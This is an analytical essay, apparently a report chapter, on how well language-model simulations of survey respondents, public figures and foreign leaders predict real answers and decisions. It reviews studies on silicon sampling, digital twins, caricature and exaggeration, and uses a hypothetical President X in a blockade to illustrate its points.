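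Leaders also avoid talking publicly about what they plan to do in secret. In 2013 Hillary Clinton told business leaders at Goldman Sachs that she had favoured intervening in Syria as covertly as possible. WikiLeaks released the transcript in October 2016. Until then, a simulation based on her published speeches would have lacked one of her clearest statements on the subject.

Leaders can also bluff when they make public threats, as Panda and Reddie pointed out about nuclear weapons, or other public commitments. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that Kennedy did not feel bound to prevent South Vietnam's defeat at any cost, despite his strong public rhetoric. Central bankers' public statements may reveal more about their decisions, because they often speak to prepare markets for a decision.

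Katagiri and Min analysed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63 to learn what shaped the White House's view of Soviet resolve. Material actions had more influence than words of any kind, and private messages were a more precise channel than public statements. The documents show what American officials found convincing, which is not always what was true. But these officials had a great deal at stake, and they gave less weight to public statements, which make up most of a simulated leader's sources.

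Other people write many of a leader's public words. *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?* (2024) points out that ghostwriters produce presidents' written addresses, and that Donald Trump's written messages differ significantly from his interviews, press conferences and tweets. Someone building a simulation can prioritize unscripted remarks, which are closer to how the leader talks. But the scripted address may be the better guide to policy if government departments have argued over every line.

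Translation makes it harder to study foreign leaders through their speeches. Müller and Ehrnst had to translate French and Italian speeches into English for their software, and found that the choice of translation made no significant difference. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025), which used language models to judge how politicians speak about one another, got significantly better results from the original language than from machine translation, even for Hungarian. The findings may differ because translation preserves counts of dictionary words better than it preserves a speaker's tone. Anyone building a simulated leader should at least keep the original text.

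Change over time is also hard to capture in a persona. Trait analysts assume that traits are fairly stable, so they average a leader's scores over many years. A stable trait is easy to write into a persona, but it cannot explain on its own why a leader who tolerated ten provocations answers the eleventh with force. If a leader's beliefs do change, as Putin's stated view of the West did in 2014, an average over the whole career obscures the change, but using only recent speeches leaves much less text to work with.

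### How far secret material fills the gaps

Intelligence agencies can answer much of this because they do not depend on speeches alone. Captured Iraqi records show how valuable private material can be. *Saddam Hussein's Decision Calculus* (2019) uses official recordings to work out the rules Saddam used to choose between courses of action. Those rules are much closer to a decision than a general score for hostility is.

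Private records can also reveal options that a leader's public doctrine seems to exclude. Middle East Forum's *Do Tyrants Heed Their Minions?* describes a closed-door debate in 1986 among the leaders of Saddam's Ba'th party, which insisted on secularism in public life. Islamism had become so popular that Saddam wanted to open a dialogue with the Muslim Brotherhood. A simulation that learned the party's doctrine from its speeches would probably have rejected the idea in convincingly Ba'thist language.

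But the tapes became available only after the United States had overthrown Saddam, and few of them date from 2002 and 2003, when he was preparing for that war. An agency watching a leader still in power must rely on scattered reports and intercepts, and some of its sources may be mistaken or lying.

Outsiders who meet a leader in private may still not learn how the leader deliberates. Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, attended almost all of President Obama's meetings with Putin and Dmitry Medvedev during McFaul's five years in the administration. He could not remember NATO expansion ever coming up. His recollection supports Dyson and Parent's view that NATO expansion was not driving Putin's policy, but it also shows that even after years of confidential talks, an outsider can still depend on what the other side chooses to raise.

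An agency could measure how much its classified files improve predictions by building two versions of the same simulated leader, one from public text alone and one from public text plus the files. It would record both sets of predictions before the leader acts. If the second version did no better, the files would be making the picture of the leader fuller without helping to predict what the leader does.

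## Evidence from simulated survey respondents

Researchers can check simulations of survey respondents against thousands of answers at once, whereas a leader makes only a few major decisions a year. They have a language model imitate each respondent, ask it the same survey questions, and compare its answers with the respondent's own. They first used this method to reproduce the opinions of groups, and later to predict individuals' answers.

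### Silicon sampling

In *Out of One, Many* (2022; published in *Political Analysis* in 2023), Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced silicon sampling using GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. For each person in several large American surveys, they wrote a short first-person backstory from that person's real details, such as ideology, party, race, sex, income and age. They then had GPT-3 continue the text and used the continuation as the simulated respondent's answer.

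The backstories correct for differences between people who write online and the public as a whole. Suppose young people wrote 70% of a model's training text but make up 40% of voters. Suppose also that 80% of the young and 40% of the old support a policy. A model that reflected its training text would put support at 68%. A silicon sample with the right mix of young and old backstories would give the true figure, 56% (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 40%).

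This works only if the model reproduces each group's opinions correctly. Argyle and colleagues called the property it needs algorithmic fidelity, meaning that ideas, attitudes and social circumstances are related in the model as they are in human groups. They proposed four criteria for it. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones, and should be able to infer the backstory from the answers. The answers should follow naturally from the backstory and show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as real data.

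In one test, GPT-3 and real people each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Readers thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists. This is impressive face validity, but only the last of the four criteria for algorithmic fidelity requires a comparison with how real people's opinions and behaviour are related. Argyle and colleagues wrote that algorithmic fidelity does not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual.

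Bisbee and colleagues then tested ChatGPT with personas of 7,530 real respondents to American election surveys. The model rated how warmly each person felt towards groups such as Muslims or the Democratic Party, on a scale from 0 to 100. Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the real one, which is a lenient test where people disagree widely. The simulated answers also varied far less than the real ones on many questions.

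The simulation reproduced relationships between characteristics and opinions less accurately. A regression coefficient estimates how much an answer changes with one characteristic, such as age, when the others stay the same. Bisbee and colleagues found that 48% of the coefficients calculated from simulated answers differed significantly from those calculated from real answers, and about a third of that 48% had the opposite sign. A researcher relying on the simulation might have concluded that older people feel warmer towards a group when they actually feel cooler.

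The same prompt also produced different results in April and July 2023, because OpenAI updated the model in between. Answers from a simulated leader that runs on a commercial model could likewise change even if the real leader's views did not.

### Newer models and the same distortions

Newer models have the same problems. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 Singaporeans who had answered questions on immigration and ethics. The averages were moderately accurate, but the simulated opinions again varied too little. They also clustered very differently from the real respondents' opinions.

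In the United States, the Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) concluded that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly. Errors were especially common for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal.

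A model that gives every persona its group's most common answer will understate the variety within groups and exaggerate the differences between them. If 60% of real Republicans and 40% of real Democrats favour a measure, for example, the simulated survey will show 100% support among Republicans and none among Democrats.

Suchecki and Florès (2026) found evidence of this mechanism in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the details of a different real person, across 28 European countries, and compared the simulated and real answers to 15 questions about attitudes. The persona accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones, depending on the model. The detail closest in meaning to the question tended to have the most influence. When the researchers removed the most influential detail, the next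 one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

Similarly, mentioning a naval career in President X's persona could largely determine the simulation's answer about a blockade, even if the real X is thinking about fuel prices.

### Where silicon sampling succeeds

Silicon sampling is better at ranking options than at measuring them exactly. Suchecki and Florès describe a method that PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive to test ideas for personal-care products. Across 57 surveys, its rankings of the products by people's intention to buy them were about 90% as reliable as those from repeating the human survey would be.

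Models can also predict which experiments will have large effects. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers who simulated 70 experiments with GPT-4 found a correlation of 0.91 between the predicted and actual effects. The human studies were preregistered, meaning the experimenters published their plans before collecting data.

The sizes of the simulated effects are less reliable. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated five experiments that real people had also completed. The simulated and real effects correlated at above 0.9, but the simulated effects were typically about five to eight times too large. So a simulated public might correctly show that one threat would alarm people more than another, but greatly overstate how alarmed they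 would be.

Success can also depend on small choices in the set-up. Suchecki and Florès cite research on the same European survey where adding the country's name to the persona raised the typical correlation between real and simulated national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) identifies four other choices that may matter: the model, its settings for randomness or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and how the questions are presented. A builder who tries many combinations and reports only the best will make the method look more accurate than it is.

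### From groups to individuals

A model can get a group's average right while failing to tell its members apart, so its predictions about individuals need a separate test. Ku and colleagues ran such a test using a 2024 survey of Taiwanese voters. They gave each model one person's answers to 28 questions and basic demographic facts, then asked it to predict that person's answers to 14 different questions. The prompt also included how the population as a whole had answered.

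Always choosing the most common answer was right 46.6% of the time. The best of the three language models, Qwen3.5, reached 52.1%. A conventional statistical model trained on other respondents' answers to the target questions reached 58.3%. The language models had no such training, so coming within about six points of it was a respectable result, but even Qwen3.5 was less than six points better than always choosing the most common answer. All three language models were fairly small ones that researchers can run on their own machines, and a leading commercial model might do better.

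The language models' accuracy varied greatly by subject. They averaged 67% on which party would best improve welfare, a question voters largely answer by party loyalty. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China, they averaged 23%, against 56% for the statistical model. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models hedge on a sensitive subject. But hedging towards the middle of the scale would normally narrow the spread of answers, and two of the three models produced a wider spread than real voters did. Whatever the cause, the low accuracy matters because governments want to simulate foreign leaders on subjects like sovereignty.

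Suchecki and Florès found that simulated answers correlated more strongly with the estimated typical answer for someone with the same profile than with the actual person's answers. The correlations were 0.59 and 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.55 and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini.

Those figures are low partly because people with the same profile answer differently. Real people's answers correlated at only 0.44 with the typical answer for their profile, so even perfectly predicting the typical answer would have missed most of the differences between individuals. To do better, a simulation needs more information about the person.

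### Interviewing a thousand people

Park and colleagues used an AI interviewer to speak to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives, families and views on society. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, took a personality test and played games for real money. The researchers put each person's interview transcript into a model's prompt and told it to imitate that person. They first used GPT-4o and later repeated the work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

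The original version of the study reported an accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey. As Ku and colleagues note, this figure is relative to people's own consistency. People do not always answer the same question the same way twice, so Park and colleagues asked participants the same questions again two weeks later and divided the simulation's accuracy by the share of answers that participants repeated. In the newer version, participants repeated 79.5% of their answers, so a simulation that matches 69.4% of a person's answers scores 69.4 ÷ 79.5, or 87%.

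The table applies this calculation to several methods in the newer version.

| Method | Answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
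| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The scaling is reasonable, but it raises the score of every method, even guessing the most common answer, which scores 75% without any information about the person. A stricter measure is how much of the gap between that guess and people's own consistency a simulation closes. Simulations based on interviews alone closed half of the 20-point gap, and those that also used survey answers closed two-thirds.

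How consistently people answer the same question is a useful benchmark for a simulation's accuracy, though not a strict limit. If someone says yes nine times out of ten, two of their answers will match about 82% of the time, but a simulation that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time.

Detailed accounts of people's lives had greatly improved predictions of their survey responses, but they did not improve predictions of their choices in games with money at stake. Players had to decide how much money to keep, give away or risk on another person's cooperation. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations from demographics missed the participants' choices by 0.27 on average, and simulations from interviews and survey answers missed by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28.

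### High accuracy with low correlation

Peng, Gui and colleagues tested digital twins on a much wider range of questions in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They created the twins by giving GPT-4.1 the answers of a panel of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and preferences. Then 1,784 of these people and their twins took part in 19 new preregistered studies, with 164 outcomes ranging from job applications to the sharing of misinformation.

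The twins had an average accuracy of 0.748 out of 1, but the average correlation between their answers and those of their human counterparts was only 0.197. The twins' answers therefore account for roughly 4% of the variation between people (0.197² ≈ 0.04).

Peng and colleagues calculate accuracy by dividing the average error by the length of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. In this invented example, four people rate their support for sanctions from 1 to 7, so the scale's length is 6.

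| Person | Real answer | Twins that confuse people | Twins that are always one point too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Carla | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| David | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| **Average error** | | 1 | 1 |
| **Accuracy** | | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| **Correlation** | | 0 | 1 |

Both sets of twins have an accuracy of 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. But the twins that are always too high still rank everyone correctly by support for sanctions, while the twins that confuse one person with another don't show who supports sanctions more strongly. Accuracy can be high simply because most answers lie near the middle of a scale, where no guess can be far wrong.

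The accuracy of 0.748 is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. Random answers scored 0.629 in the same studies. The model scored 0.734 with no information about the person and 0.746 with 14 demographic facts. The hundreds of other answers in the full persona added only 0.002, which was not a significant improvement. They improved correlation more. It was 0.080 with no persona, 0.145 with demographics and 0.197 with the full persona. The twins were therefore slightly better at telling people apart than at predicting an individual's answers.

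Group averages were not especially accurate either. Peng and colleagues estimate that the twins' average answer to a question was about as precise as the average from a survey of ten real people.

The language model's limits only partly explain its weak predictions. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 participants' answers to each target question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. Either the 500 questions missed much of what drives people's choices, or those choices are inherently hard to predict. Without any answers to the target questions, the language model matched the correlation of a statistical model trained on about 180 people's answers.

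### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues identified five ways the twins misrepresented their human counterparts. The last column of the table describes how each distortion might appear in a simulation of President X.

| Distortion | What happened in the studies | Possible effect on a simulated President X |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient individuation | The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes | X and a rival president respond to the blockade in much the same way |
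| Stereotyping | Twins resembled simulations from demographics more than they resembled the real people | X behaves like a generic former naval officer |
| Representation bias | Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics | The method works worse if X is a radical |
| Ideological biases | Twins trusted other people more than real participants did, and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm | X is too ready to believe the neighbour's promises |
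| Hyper-rationality | Twins knew facts that people did not, and made fewer errors of reasoning | X knows exactly how long the fuel will last |

Some of the evidence for stereotyping and insufficient individuation needs careful interpretation. Two simulations on the same model share its tendencies, while real people's answers also vary because they lose attention or change their minds. This human inconsistency explains some of the difference between the twins and the people they simulate. But it cannot explain why simulations given full personas were barely more accurate than those given 14 demographic facts, since both were compared with the same people's answers.

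Hyper-rationality is a particular problem in simulating leaders, because leaders often act on false beliefs. If a leader wrongly thinks a neighbouring country is bluffing, a simulation that weighs the evidence correctly will predict the wrong decision.

The twins did sometimes reproduce human irrationality if it was well known. They showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic experiment but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues attribute this to leakage from published research in the training data. The same problem may explain why models always invaded Russia in 1812 in the Napoleonic war games.

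### Why the two studies differ

Park and colleagues looked for the same distortions and got better results. Simulations based on interviews and survey answers reduced seven of eight statistical distortions by about half compared with simulations based on demographics. Their answers matched the real person's 73% of the time and those of a simulation given no personal information 64% of the time, so they were closer to the individual than to the model's default. They were no less hyper-rational in the games.

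The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Park and colleagues predicted answers to a well-known survey whose subjects often come up when people talk about their lives. They removed questions that duplicated the interview, but participants had still stated the answer to about one question in ten during their interviews and given grounds for inferring it for about four in ten more. Peng and colleagues used new studies, some on subjects far from anything the participants had discussed before.

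A better model may also have helped, but Peng and colleagues tried several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and no version of their twins had an average correlation above 0.232. In their tests, Centaur, the model trained on millions of choices from psychology experiments, did worse than GPT-4.1.

Commercial interests are also at stake. Three members of Park's team co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, but only after they had designed the study and collected the data. Simile has raised $100 million, according to Peng and colleagues.

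### What carries over to leaders

Errors that cancel out across a sample can remain when a model simulates one leader. If a model makes half the members of a parliament too hostile and the other half too friendly, it may still get the average right, but if it simulates only President X and makes the president too hostile, there is no opposite error to offset that one.

Repeated runs cannot remove such a bias, and they also vary too little. Suchecki and Florès found that the variation across repeated answers from one persona was only 12% of the variation in real people's answers that the profile could not explain. A hundred runs of President X may therefore reflect the model's narrow idea of X rather than the range of things X might do.

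Survey results might underestimate how well a model can simulate a leader, because its training text contains thousands of articles about a prominent president but little or nothing about the participants in these studies. This coverage also makes leakage more likely, where the training text already includes the decisions the model is asked to predict.

Giving a model more text about a leader may help only a little. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the interview with a bullet-point summary, which left out the person's own way of speaking, gave 68.7%. Peng and colleagues found that a summary about a tenth as long as the full persona worked almost as well. If a model already has many of President X's speeches, another will probably add little unless it contains new information about the kind of decision X now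 faces.

Interviews are also better evidence than speeches. Park's participants had little to gain by misleading an AI interviewer, and the interviewer could ask follow-up questions. Analysts can rarely interview a foreign leader. Peng's twins matched their human counterparts less well on political questions and on questions where people wanted to look good. Most of a leader's public record is political and comes from situations where the leader wanted to look good.

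Leaders rarely make major decisions, which creates two further problems. First, Park and colleagues got their best result, 75.2%, by training a model on other participants' answers to the same questions it had to predict, but a builder can't collect the choices of hundreds of other presidents in X's position. Second, nobody can put X through the same blockade twice to see how consistent X is. So if a simulation is right 60% of the time, nobody can tell whether it is a poor simulation or whether X is too erratic for any simulation to do much better.

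Some analysts may need only a comparison, such as whether a leader is more likely than a predecessor to accept talks. Peng's twins were somewhat better at this kind of task than at others, but the advantage was small. If answers follow a bell-shaped distribution, twins with a correlation of 0.20 would rank two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

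## Convincing imitation and caricature

Researchers have compared convincing imitations with what public figures really said, and have measured how far models exaggerate the traits that make someone recognisable.

### Generated answers on *Question Time*

For *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024), Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues took questions from thirty episodes of the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. Half of the guests who had answered them were politicians, and the rest included business people, journalists and doctors. ChatGPT answered each question in the role of the guest who had been asked it on air. A representative sample of 948 Britons rated real and generated answers for coherence, relevance and authenticity (how likely the answer was to have come from the named person).

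The generated answers got higher ratings on all three. Herbold and colleagues report the differences as Cohen's d, which measures the gap between ratings relative to their spread. For authenticity, d was 0.66 (a medium effect) when participants saw one answer at a time and 0.22 (a small effect) when they saw the real and generated answers side by side. Participants thought about half of the generated answers differed in content from the real ones and only about a third were similar. Similarity and authenticity had a correlation of −0.16, so answers that made the same points as the real guest did not tend to seem more authentic.

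A generated answer that differs from what the guest said could still be one the guest would give. A minister who blames hospital waiting lists on funding one night might sincerely blame staffing the next, and nobody asked the guests whether they would have endorsed the generated answers. But the ratings could not show which generated answers matched what the guest had said.

Participants who saw one answer at a time could only check whether it fitted their general impression of the guest. They did check this, since they found real answers less authentic when Herbold and colleagues attributed them to another public figure than when the right name was attached (d = 0.46). A model trained on many articles about a guest can match that impression, and it also writes more smoothly than people talk on live television. Real guests often said "I think" and strayed from the question, whereas the generated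 answers rarely contained such phrases and quite often reused every word of the question. The smoother writing probably made the generated answers seem more authentic as well as more coherent, although Herbold and colleagues did not test this.

Ratings from the participants most familiar with the guests followed almost the same pattern, so knowing the guests well did not obviously help. Specialists know far more about a foreign leader than television viewers know about a panellist, but they too usually judge a simulation without a real answer to compare it with. The experts who rated a simulated Russia did so.

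Suppose the simulated President X says in one run that a sailor never surrenders a strait, and in another that a sailor knows how terrible war is and will negotiate. Both replies sound like X, but they lead to opposite decisions. Similarly, the simulated legislators in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* often mentioned their party and European group when explaining a vote. Those details make an explanation sound authentic whether or not the simulation predicts the vote correctly.

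### Comparing simulations with later interviews

*InterviewSim*, a newer test, compares simulations with people's recorded interviews instead of relying on human impressions. Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) collected more than 23,000 interviews with 1,000 public figures in eight fields, including public service. They built simulations from the oldest 80% of each person's interviews and tested them on questions from the most recent 20%.

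The main test used 30,355 questions and covered 100 people with especially long records. GPT-4.1 answered as each person, and three other models scored how closely its answers matched the person's real answers in content. A score of 1 meant the answer contradicted the real one or missed its content completely, 3 meant moderate overlap, and 5 meant high similarity.

| What GPT-4.1 received | GPT-4o's score | Claude's score | Gemini's score |
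|---|---|---|---|
| The person's name | 3.27 | 2.21 | 2.60 |
| The name and 100 relevant earlier answers | 3.52 | 2.61 | 2.94 |

Retrieval helped, but no method scored above 3.54 with any of the three judges. The judges were unreliable about small differences. When their scores for two answers were one point apart, human annotators agreed with them about which was closer to the real answer only 45.6% of the time, compared with 93.6% when the scores were three points apart.

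Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on each person's interviews and compared it with the same model given 100 earlier answers in its prompt. Fine-tuning raised the match with the person's personality profile from 74.8% to 77.8%, but it also raised the share of answers that contradicted known facts about the person from 13.8% to 16.6%. They conclude that fine-tuning captures how people communicate but not what they know. A builder who fine-tunes a model on X's speeches could therefore make it more convincing but less accurate.

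Li and colleagues keep the people's identities secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them led a government. The test also concerns what people said in later interviews, and their choices may be harder to predict. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a model used transcripts of hour-long interviews with 46 adults to predict how each would then answer 25 dilemmas. For 85% of the model's errors, an audit found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's real choice over the alternatives. The researchers conclude that such interviews reveal traits but not "decision policies", the rules by which people choose.

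### Defining and measuring caricature

A simulation can be recognisable but wrong because it is a caricature. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines a caricature as a simulation that differs recognisably from a generic one (individuation) and in which the subject's defining traits crowd out a meaningful response to the question (exaggeration). A total distortion is not a caricature, because nobody could recognise the subject in it.

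Their method can be applied to President X by having a model write 100 replies to each of three prompts.

| Set of replies | Prompt |
|---|---|
| X on the blockade | President X comments on the blockade |
| Any president on the blockade | A president comments on the blockade |
| X on no topic | President X makes a comment |

The first step tests individuation, which means checking whether the simulated X's replies differ from those of an unnamed president. As in retrieval, software converts each reply into a list of numbers. A simple program called a classifier is trained on 80% of the replies to distinguish "X on the blockade" from "any president on the blockade", and then sorts the remaining 20%. The analysis continues if the classifier sorts 95% of those correctly. If it sorts only half correctly, the simulated X is no different from any other president, so it cannot be a caricature and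 the analysis stops.

The next step measures exaggeration. The software finds the words that best separate "X on no topic" from "any president on the blockade". The first set might favour "sailor" and "honour", and the second "tanker" and "insurance". It averages the number lists for each group of words and subtracts the blockade average from the X average, which gives a direction pointing from the topic towards the persona. It then calculates how closely each set of replies points that way, using a measure called cosine similarity that runs from −1 to 1. The score is:

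Exaggeration = (X on the blockade − any president on the blockade) ÷ (X on no topic − any president on the blockade)

Suppose the three averages are 0.20 for X on the blockade, −0.10 for any president on the blockade and 0.30 for X with no topic. The score is (0.20 + 0.10) ÷ (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. A score of 0 would mean that X discusses the blockade much as any president would, and a score of 1 would mean that the blockade makes little difference to what X says. Here the score is closer to 1, so the replies are mostly about being X.

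Cheng and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4 with 15 personas, such as "conservative" and "80-year-old". Its portrayals of political personas and several ethnic minorities were among the most exaggerated. General topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones. An analyst might therefore learn more by asking whether X would let a damaged tanker through the strait than by asking for X's views on naval security.

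The method can be applied to an individual, but Cheng and colleagues tested it only on social groups. It also compares a model's outputs only with one another, so a low score does not mean that a simulation is accurate. The simulated women scored low even though some of their posts were stereotypes, such as praise for a new vacuum cleaner. A high score does not prove that a simulation is wrong either, because the real X might bring up the navy in every answer. An analyst could check by scoring X's real remarks about an earlier blockade in the same way. If they also scored near 0.75, the simulation would be a fair likeness in this respect.

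### How far models exaggerate

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, compared models' descriptions of American political parties with real survey answers. They started from a well-known error in human judgement. People tend to overestimate how common a trait is in a group if it is representative, meaning much more common there than elsewhere:

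Representativeness = share of the group with the trait ÷ share of a comparison group with the trait

About 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide. The ratio is above 5, so red hair is highly representative of the Irish, although nine in ten don't have it.

The researchers asked models where each party stands on ten issues, mostly on scales from 1 to 7, and compared the answers with the average positions of the party's supporters. A number called γ (gamma) measures the exaggeration:

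Predicted position = real position + γ × (real position − other party's real position)

If γ is 0, the prediction is exact. If γ is positive, the prediction exaggerates a real difference. Suppose Republicans average 4.5 on some issue and Democrats 3.5. Human survey respondents, whose guesses had an average γ of 0.44, would place Republicans at 4.94. GPT-4, with a γ of 0.89, would place them at 5.39, and GPT-3.5 and Gemini, both with a γ of 1.66, would place them at 6.16. All six models that Jeoung and colleagues tested exaggerated more than people did on average, though the amount varied widely between issues.

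Some of this may not be exaggeration, because the models were asked to place the party, while the comparison used its supporters' own views, and a party's official platform can be more extreme than its voters. But the human respondents also placed the party, so this difference cannot easily explain why the models' placements were more extreme than the respondents' placements.

Newer models also seem to judge the order of parties better than the distance between them. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) tested seven of them on how much eight parties emphasize ten issues. The models could rank the parties but could not place them accurately. Silicon sampling showed the same pattern.

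Jeoung and colleagues tried three prompts that might reduce exaggeration. In the first, they warned the model about the error. In the second, they asked it for reasons. In the third, they showed the model its first answer with the warning and asked for a revision. They measured the effect with κ (kappa). To calculate it, they found the answer that most distinguished one party from the other in the model's responses, then divided that answer's representativeness by the share of the party's real supporters who gave it. A high κ means the model relies heavily on a distinctive answer that few supporters choose.

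| Model | No special prompt | Warning | Reasons | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 114.7 | 26.7 | 32.7 | 25.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83.3 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 42.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.0 | 21.7 | 19.2 | 40.9 |
| Gemini | 45.1 | 26.9 | 23.4 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.0 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.8 | 16.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |

Asking for reasons was the only prompt that lowered κ in all six models, but on a second questionnaire, about moral values, it raised κ slightly in two of them. A lower κ is not always better. The real survey answers had a κ of 17.8, so Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 were already relying less on distinctive answers than the data justified. Someone using these prompts on a simulated leader would still have to compare the results with the leader's record.

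### When more detail makes it worse

Giving a model more of a person's own words can make its imitation more of a caricature. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,186 real people who had discussed the 2024 US election on X, formerly Twitter. In one version, they gave the model only the person's political leaning. In the other, they gave it the person's username, biography and 30 of their posts. The model then replied to a post that the real person had answered.

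The additional posts brought the range of vocabulary closer to that of real users. They also raised the share of DeepSeek's replies on the expected side from about 45% to 95% when it simulated Republican-leaning users. But for politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. The posts helped the model imitate partisans but also led it to attribute partisanship to people who showed little. With the posts, DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as real users did, and slogans such as #MAGA up to 10 to 15 times as often.

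Not every model showed this effect. The larger of two Google models reproduced users' politics fairly well. The sample contained only political posts, so the models had no examples of these people discussing anything else. Much of a leader's public record is also limited to politics.

Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, offer an explanation. They created personas from American survey answers and let up to 500 simulated users interact on a Twitter-like platform. With full personas, the users split almost completely into partisan camps. When the researchers deleted a few statements about party membership, past votes, and people or groups the user loved or hated, ties between users of different parties rose close to the level in real networks. This happened even though the personas still included each user's ideology and main political concerns.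 Adding non-political interests did not reduce the polarisation.

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem is salience, or how much a subject matters to someone at a given moment. A survey records people's opinions whether or not they care about the subject, and a persona turns each opinion into an instruction that is always active. The explanation is tentative, and no version of the personas matched every measure of real networks, but a builder can still use it to test a persona. If X's persona includes the promise never to give up the strait, the builder can delete that sentence and run the blockade again. If the simulated X switches from sending warships to offering talks, the prediction depends on one campaign promise, and the builder needs evidence that the promise still governs what the real X does.

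Safety training can also distort how a model portrays an adversary. In *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), models playing fictional villains often replaced subtle manipulation with open hostility. The researchers suspect that safety training penalises deceptive language more heavily than aggression. The study tested only fictional characters, but if the same happens with real leaders, a simulated adversary may issue threats where the real one would make a false promise.

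### What models' ratings of leaders show

A model's own attitude towards a leader may also distort its imitation of them. Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, asked eight models 39 questions about the leaders of 197 countries, such as whether they approved of the leader and whether the leader could get things done. They combined the answers into a score from −1 (unfavourable) to 1 (favourable).

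In English, all eight models gave democratic leaders a higher average rating than authoritarian ones. In Mandarin, all eight rated authoritarian leaders higher than they had in English, and the gap between the two groups narrowed in six models. For the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, the gap fell from 0.18 to 0.05.

The country that produced a model can also affect how it rates leaders, but models don't always favour their own country's leader. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate six leaders from 1 to 5. DeepSeek, the Chinese model, rated Xi Jinping higher than the American and French models did, especially in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. But it consistently rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi, and the French model, Mistral, rated Macron no higher than the others did.

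These ratings measure approval, and neither study asked a model to speak or choose as a leader. A model could predict Vladimir Putin's decisions well despite giving him low marks, just as an analyst can understand a leader without liking him. It could also be bad at predicting a leader it rates highly.

Approval might still affect imitation indirectly. Chang and colleagues instructed DeepSeek and GPT-4o to hold a particular opinion of a leader, then asked whether they agreed with false statements about him. The more favourable the assigned opinion, the more the models agreed with flattering falsehoods, such as that Putin rides bears. So an attitude in the prompt can change what a model accepts as true about a leader. The study doesn't show whether a model's ordinary ratings of a leader have the same effect when it plays him. A builder could test this by creating the same simulated Xi on an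 American and a Chinese model, questioning both in English and Mandarin, and comparing their choices with what Xi later does.

### When emphasis becomes error

Builders can reasonably object that a leader's distinctive traits are real. Without the naval past and the promise about the strait, a simulated X would be a generic president, of little use for predicting X in particular. Cheng and colleagues accept that a persona can legitimately affect an answer, and they do not count individuation alone as caricature. Too little individuality is also an error, and Peng's digital twins showed both this error and stereotyping.

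Whether a simulation is right to emphasise a leader's trait depends partly on the topic. Putin's speeches, for example, were far more hostile on terrorism than on other subjects. A simulated Putin who was equally harsh about trade would be inaccurate, even though readers would easily recognise him.

Emphasis also becomes an error when a model predicts a leader's most distinctive response instead of the most likely one. Suppose President X met 8 of 10 past incidents with a protest note and 2 with force, while other presidents in similar incidents used force 5% of the time and protest notes otherwise. X is still most likely to send a protest note, even though X uses force more often than other presidents do.

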